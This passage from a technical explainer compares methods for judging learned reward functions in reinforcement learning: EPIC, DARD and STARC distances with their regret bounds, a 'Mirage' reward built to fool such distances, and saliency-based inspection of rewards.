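| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

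The distance, computed without data from the altered maze, still separates the two learned rewards that work there from the two AIRL rewards that don't. This is a real success, but an easy one, because the two groups are far apart. However, within the better group, the reward with the larger distance led to the higher return in the altered maze. In a further test, the distance closely tracked suboptimality during reward learning.

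Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to fool such methods. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and the expert is even less likely to. With samples from either one alone, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than anything the algorithms learned, yet policies trained on it do about as badly as any in the table. Samples from a mixture of the two reveal the difference, because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off the path. Even with the mixture, Mirage is about as far from the true reward as the state-only AIRL reward, which led to a clearly better return in the altered maze.

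A narrow sample can make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as state-only AIRL's 0.713. They tried four deliberately poor samples and report that the ranking of the learned rewards changed in only one. Their figures show that it changed in two, because a policy that headed for the wrong corner also reversed the order of the AIRL rewards.

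Correlating the returns of whole episodes is simpler than EPIC, but shaping distorts the result whenever the starting state varies, because it shifts each episode's return by the potential of its starting state. On the task with a point on a line, this simpler distance was 0.56 even though the two rewards were equivalent.

### Keeping to possible steps

EPIC samples the start and end states of each step independently, so many of the steps it evaluates are impossible. In a corridor of ten rooms where a robot can stay put or move to an adjacent room, only 28 of the 100 pairs of rooms are possible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward has a sensible value for that step, but a neural network trained on real movements can output almost any value, and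 EPIC includes those values in its averages.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces the independent draws with a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one predicted after s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still pair states that no single move connects, because S″ is predicted from s′ rather than from S′, but the error is small. For a move from room 5 to room 6, the longest jump DARD evaluates is from room 4 to room 7, whereas EPIC evaluates jumps from one end of the corridor to the other. In simulated tasks with several moving agents and with a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the other distances did for learned rewards.

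Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use, which is hard to assume when testing a reward for changed dynamics. DARD leaves out errors on steps that can't happen under the original dynamics, but those errors may matter after a change. In the example of the two corridors that change places, the learned reward assigned −100 to going right into L. That step never happens under the original layout, so DARD with the original model would ignore the −100. Once the corridors swap, an agent encounters that step. EPIC's averages would include the −100, but they also count errors that may never matter.

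*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions. This is common because a robot's recordings often contain only one or two of the moves available from each state. An average over so few moves gives little information about that state's potential.

### Bounds in both directions

EPIC removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between the possible outcomes of one action. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) shows that this can make the distance badly wrong. In the example of the bridge that is jammed half the time, suppose both the true and the learned reward add 1,000 for a clear crossing and subtract 1,000 for a jam. These amounts cancel on average, leaving the bridge worth 1 under the true reward and 0.6 under the learned one. The tunnel is worth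 0.8 under both. The two rewards correlate almost perfectly because the 1,000s are so much larger than the other differences, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. Yet an agent trained on the learned reward takes the tunnel and loses 0.2, which is the whole gap between the best and the worst policy.

EPIC's regret bound remains true here, because it is proportional to the size of the reward's numbers, and they are huge. But what matters is how much of the available return the agent loses. STARC distances therefore begin with a canonical form that also averages over next states, for instance

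C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ now follows the actual dynamics and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. In the bridge example, V is 0.9 under the true reward, so the bridge gets 0.1 and the tunnel −0.1. Under the learned reward they get −0.1 and 0.1. After dividing each pair by its length, the distance between them is 2, the largest possible.

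Theorem 1 of the paper gives an upper bound. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

G(π₁) − G(π₂) ≤ U × (max G − min G) × d

where G is the true return, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. This covers any pair of policies, so it also applies to training that stops early, whereas the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved covers only optimal policies. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of the same form with another constant, L. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks this way, the loss is at least L × (max G − min G) × d. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

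The proofs show that U and L exist but don't give convenient values for them, so an engineer can't calculate the maximum loss from a distance of 0.1. The lower bound also concerns the worst pair of policies, both of which may be poor. A learned reward can therefore have the same optimal policy as the true reward and still be a nonzero distance from it.

### Whether the bounds survive new dynamics

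STARC distances do not carry over to changed dynamics, because they average over next states using one particular transition law. The earlier learned reward, which swapped the values of a clear bridge and a jam, shows the problem. When jams happen half the time, it gives the bridge the right average value, so its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. When jams rise to 90%, it still favours the bridge although the tunnel is now better, and the distance rises to 2. The distance of 0 was correct for the original dynamics, but it could not reveal that the reward would fail under the new ones. EPIC distance doesn't depend on the dynamics, and it is above 0 for these two rewards even before the change.

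*STARC* suggests using the transition law of the new environment. This works if that environment is known and available for sampling, and it takes less computation than training a policy there, but the user has to repeat the process for every change they want to test. The paper also describes versions that do not depend on the dynamics, but these have weaker guarantees.

This dependence on a single environment also makes a lower bound possible. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound for arbitrary environments, since even a terrible reward does no harm in an environment where every policy earns the same return.

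*STARC* compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built in the same way. Changing how the STARC distance measures size raised its correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice for EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052. The experiment computed regret and distance under the same dynamics, so these correlations do not measure transfer.

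Estimation is harder in continuous environments. In the arm-reaching task Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is correct, so the estimates can rank candidates, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

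### Looking at what the reward responds to

All of these distances require a true reward for comparison, which engineers seldom have outside a benchmark. Inspection relies on a person's judgment instead. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects a network's output, to learned rewards. For a camera image, a saliency map might show that the reward depends on the position of a shadow and hardly at all on the object the robot should grasp.

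"Understanding Learned Reward Functions" found that learned rewards are often computed in surprising ways that rely on incidental features of the environment. Knowing which features a reward relies on suggests what to change in a transfer test. For example, if a reward depends on a shadow, an engineer can test it by moving the lamp that casts the shadow.

Michaud and colleagues also found that existing tools often highlight changes in the reward that don't matter. Potential shaping could cause this. In the two-state example, the agent's goal is to be in Y, but the shaped reward is 10 for entering Y and −10 for leaving it, so someone inspecting those numbers might conclude that the goal is mainly to cross between the states. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before displaying it,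 and report that the result is often much easier to understand.

Inspecting a learned reward reveals a mistake only if the person recognises it on sight, whereas measuring the reward's distance from the true reward does not depend on this. A reward that puts weight on a shadow is plainly wrong, but a small, mistaken bonus for being on a bridge looks reasonable to anyone who knows that the bridge is the quick way across.

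When no true reward is available, evaluators can also measure the distances between several learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards, learned by different methods or from different data, is more likely to be correct. That is plausible if the methods make different errors. But if every recorded attempt at feeding a person keeps the spoon in front of the face, several algorithms may make the same error and agree that moving it further back is always better.

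### Steps that nobody samples

A retraining test has an advantage over a distance because training pushes the policy towards states with a high learned reward. In the maze, the new policies trained on Mirage did badly even though random and expert samples had made it look nearly perfect. EPIC's regret bound requires the sample to cover the steps that the best policy for the learned reward would take. The surest way to find those steps is to train that policy, which the distance was meant to avoid. A practical compromise would be to train one policy briefly on each learned reward and add its steps to the sample. Even a half-trained policy would probably move towards states with a wrongly high reward more often than an expert does.

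Neither approach catches an error about an unseen feature if the test also lacks that feature. Suppose a learned reward gives lava +100, the true reward gives it −100, and the two agree on everything else. If the sample contains only states from a Lavaland map of dirt and grass, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0, and a policy retrained on that map would also score perfectly. Adding lava to the retraining map would expose the error if the agent could reach it. Adding lava states to the sample would expose it in the distance, without building a map or training anything, but somebody has to think of lava and specify how bad it is.
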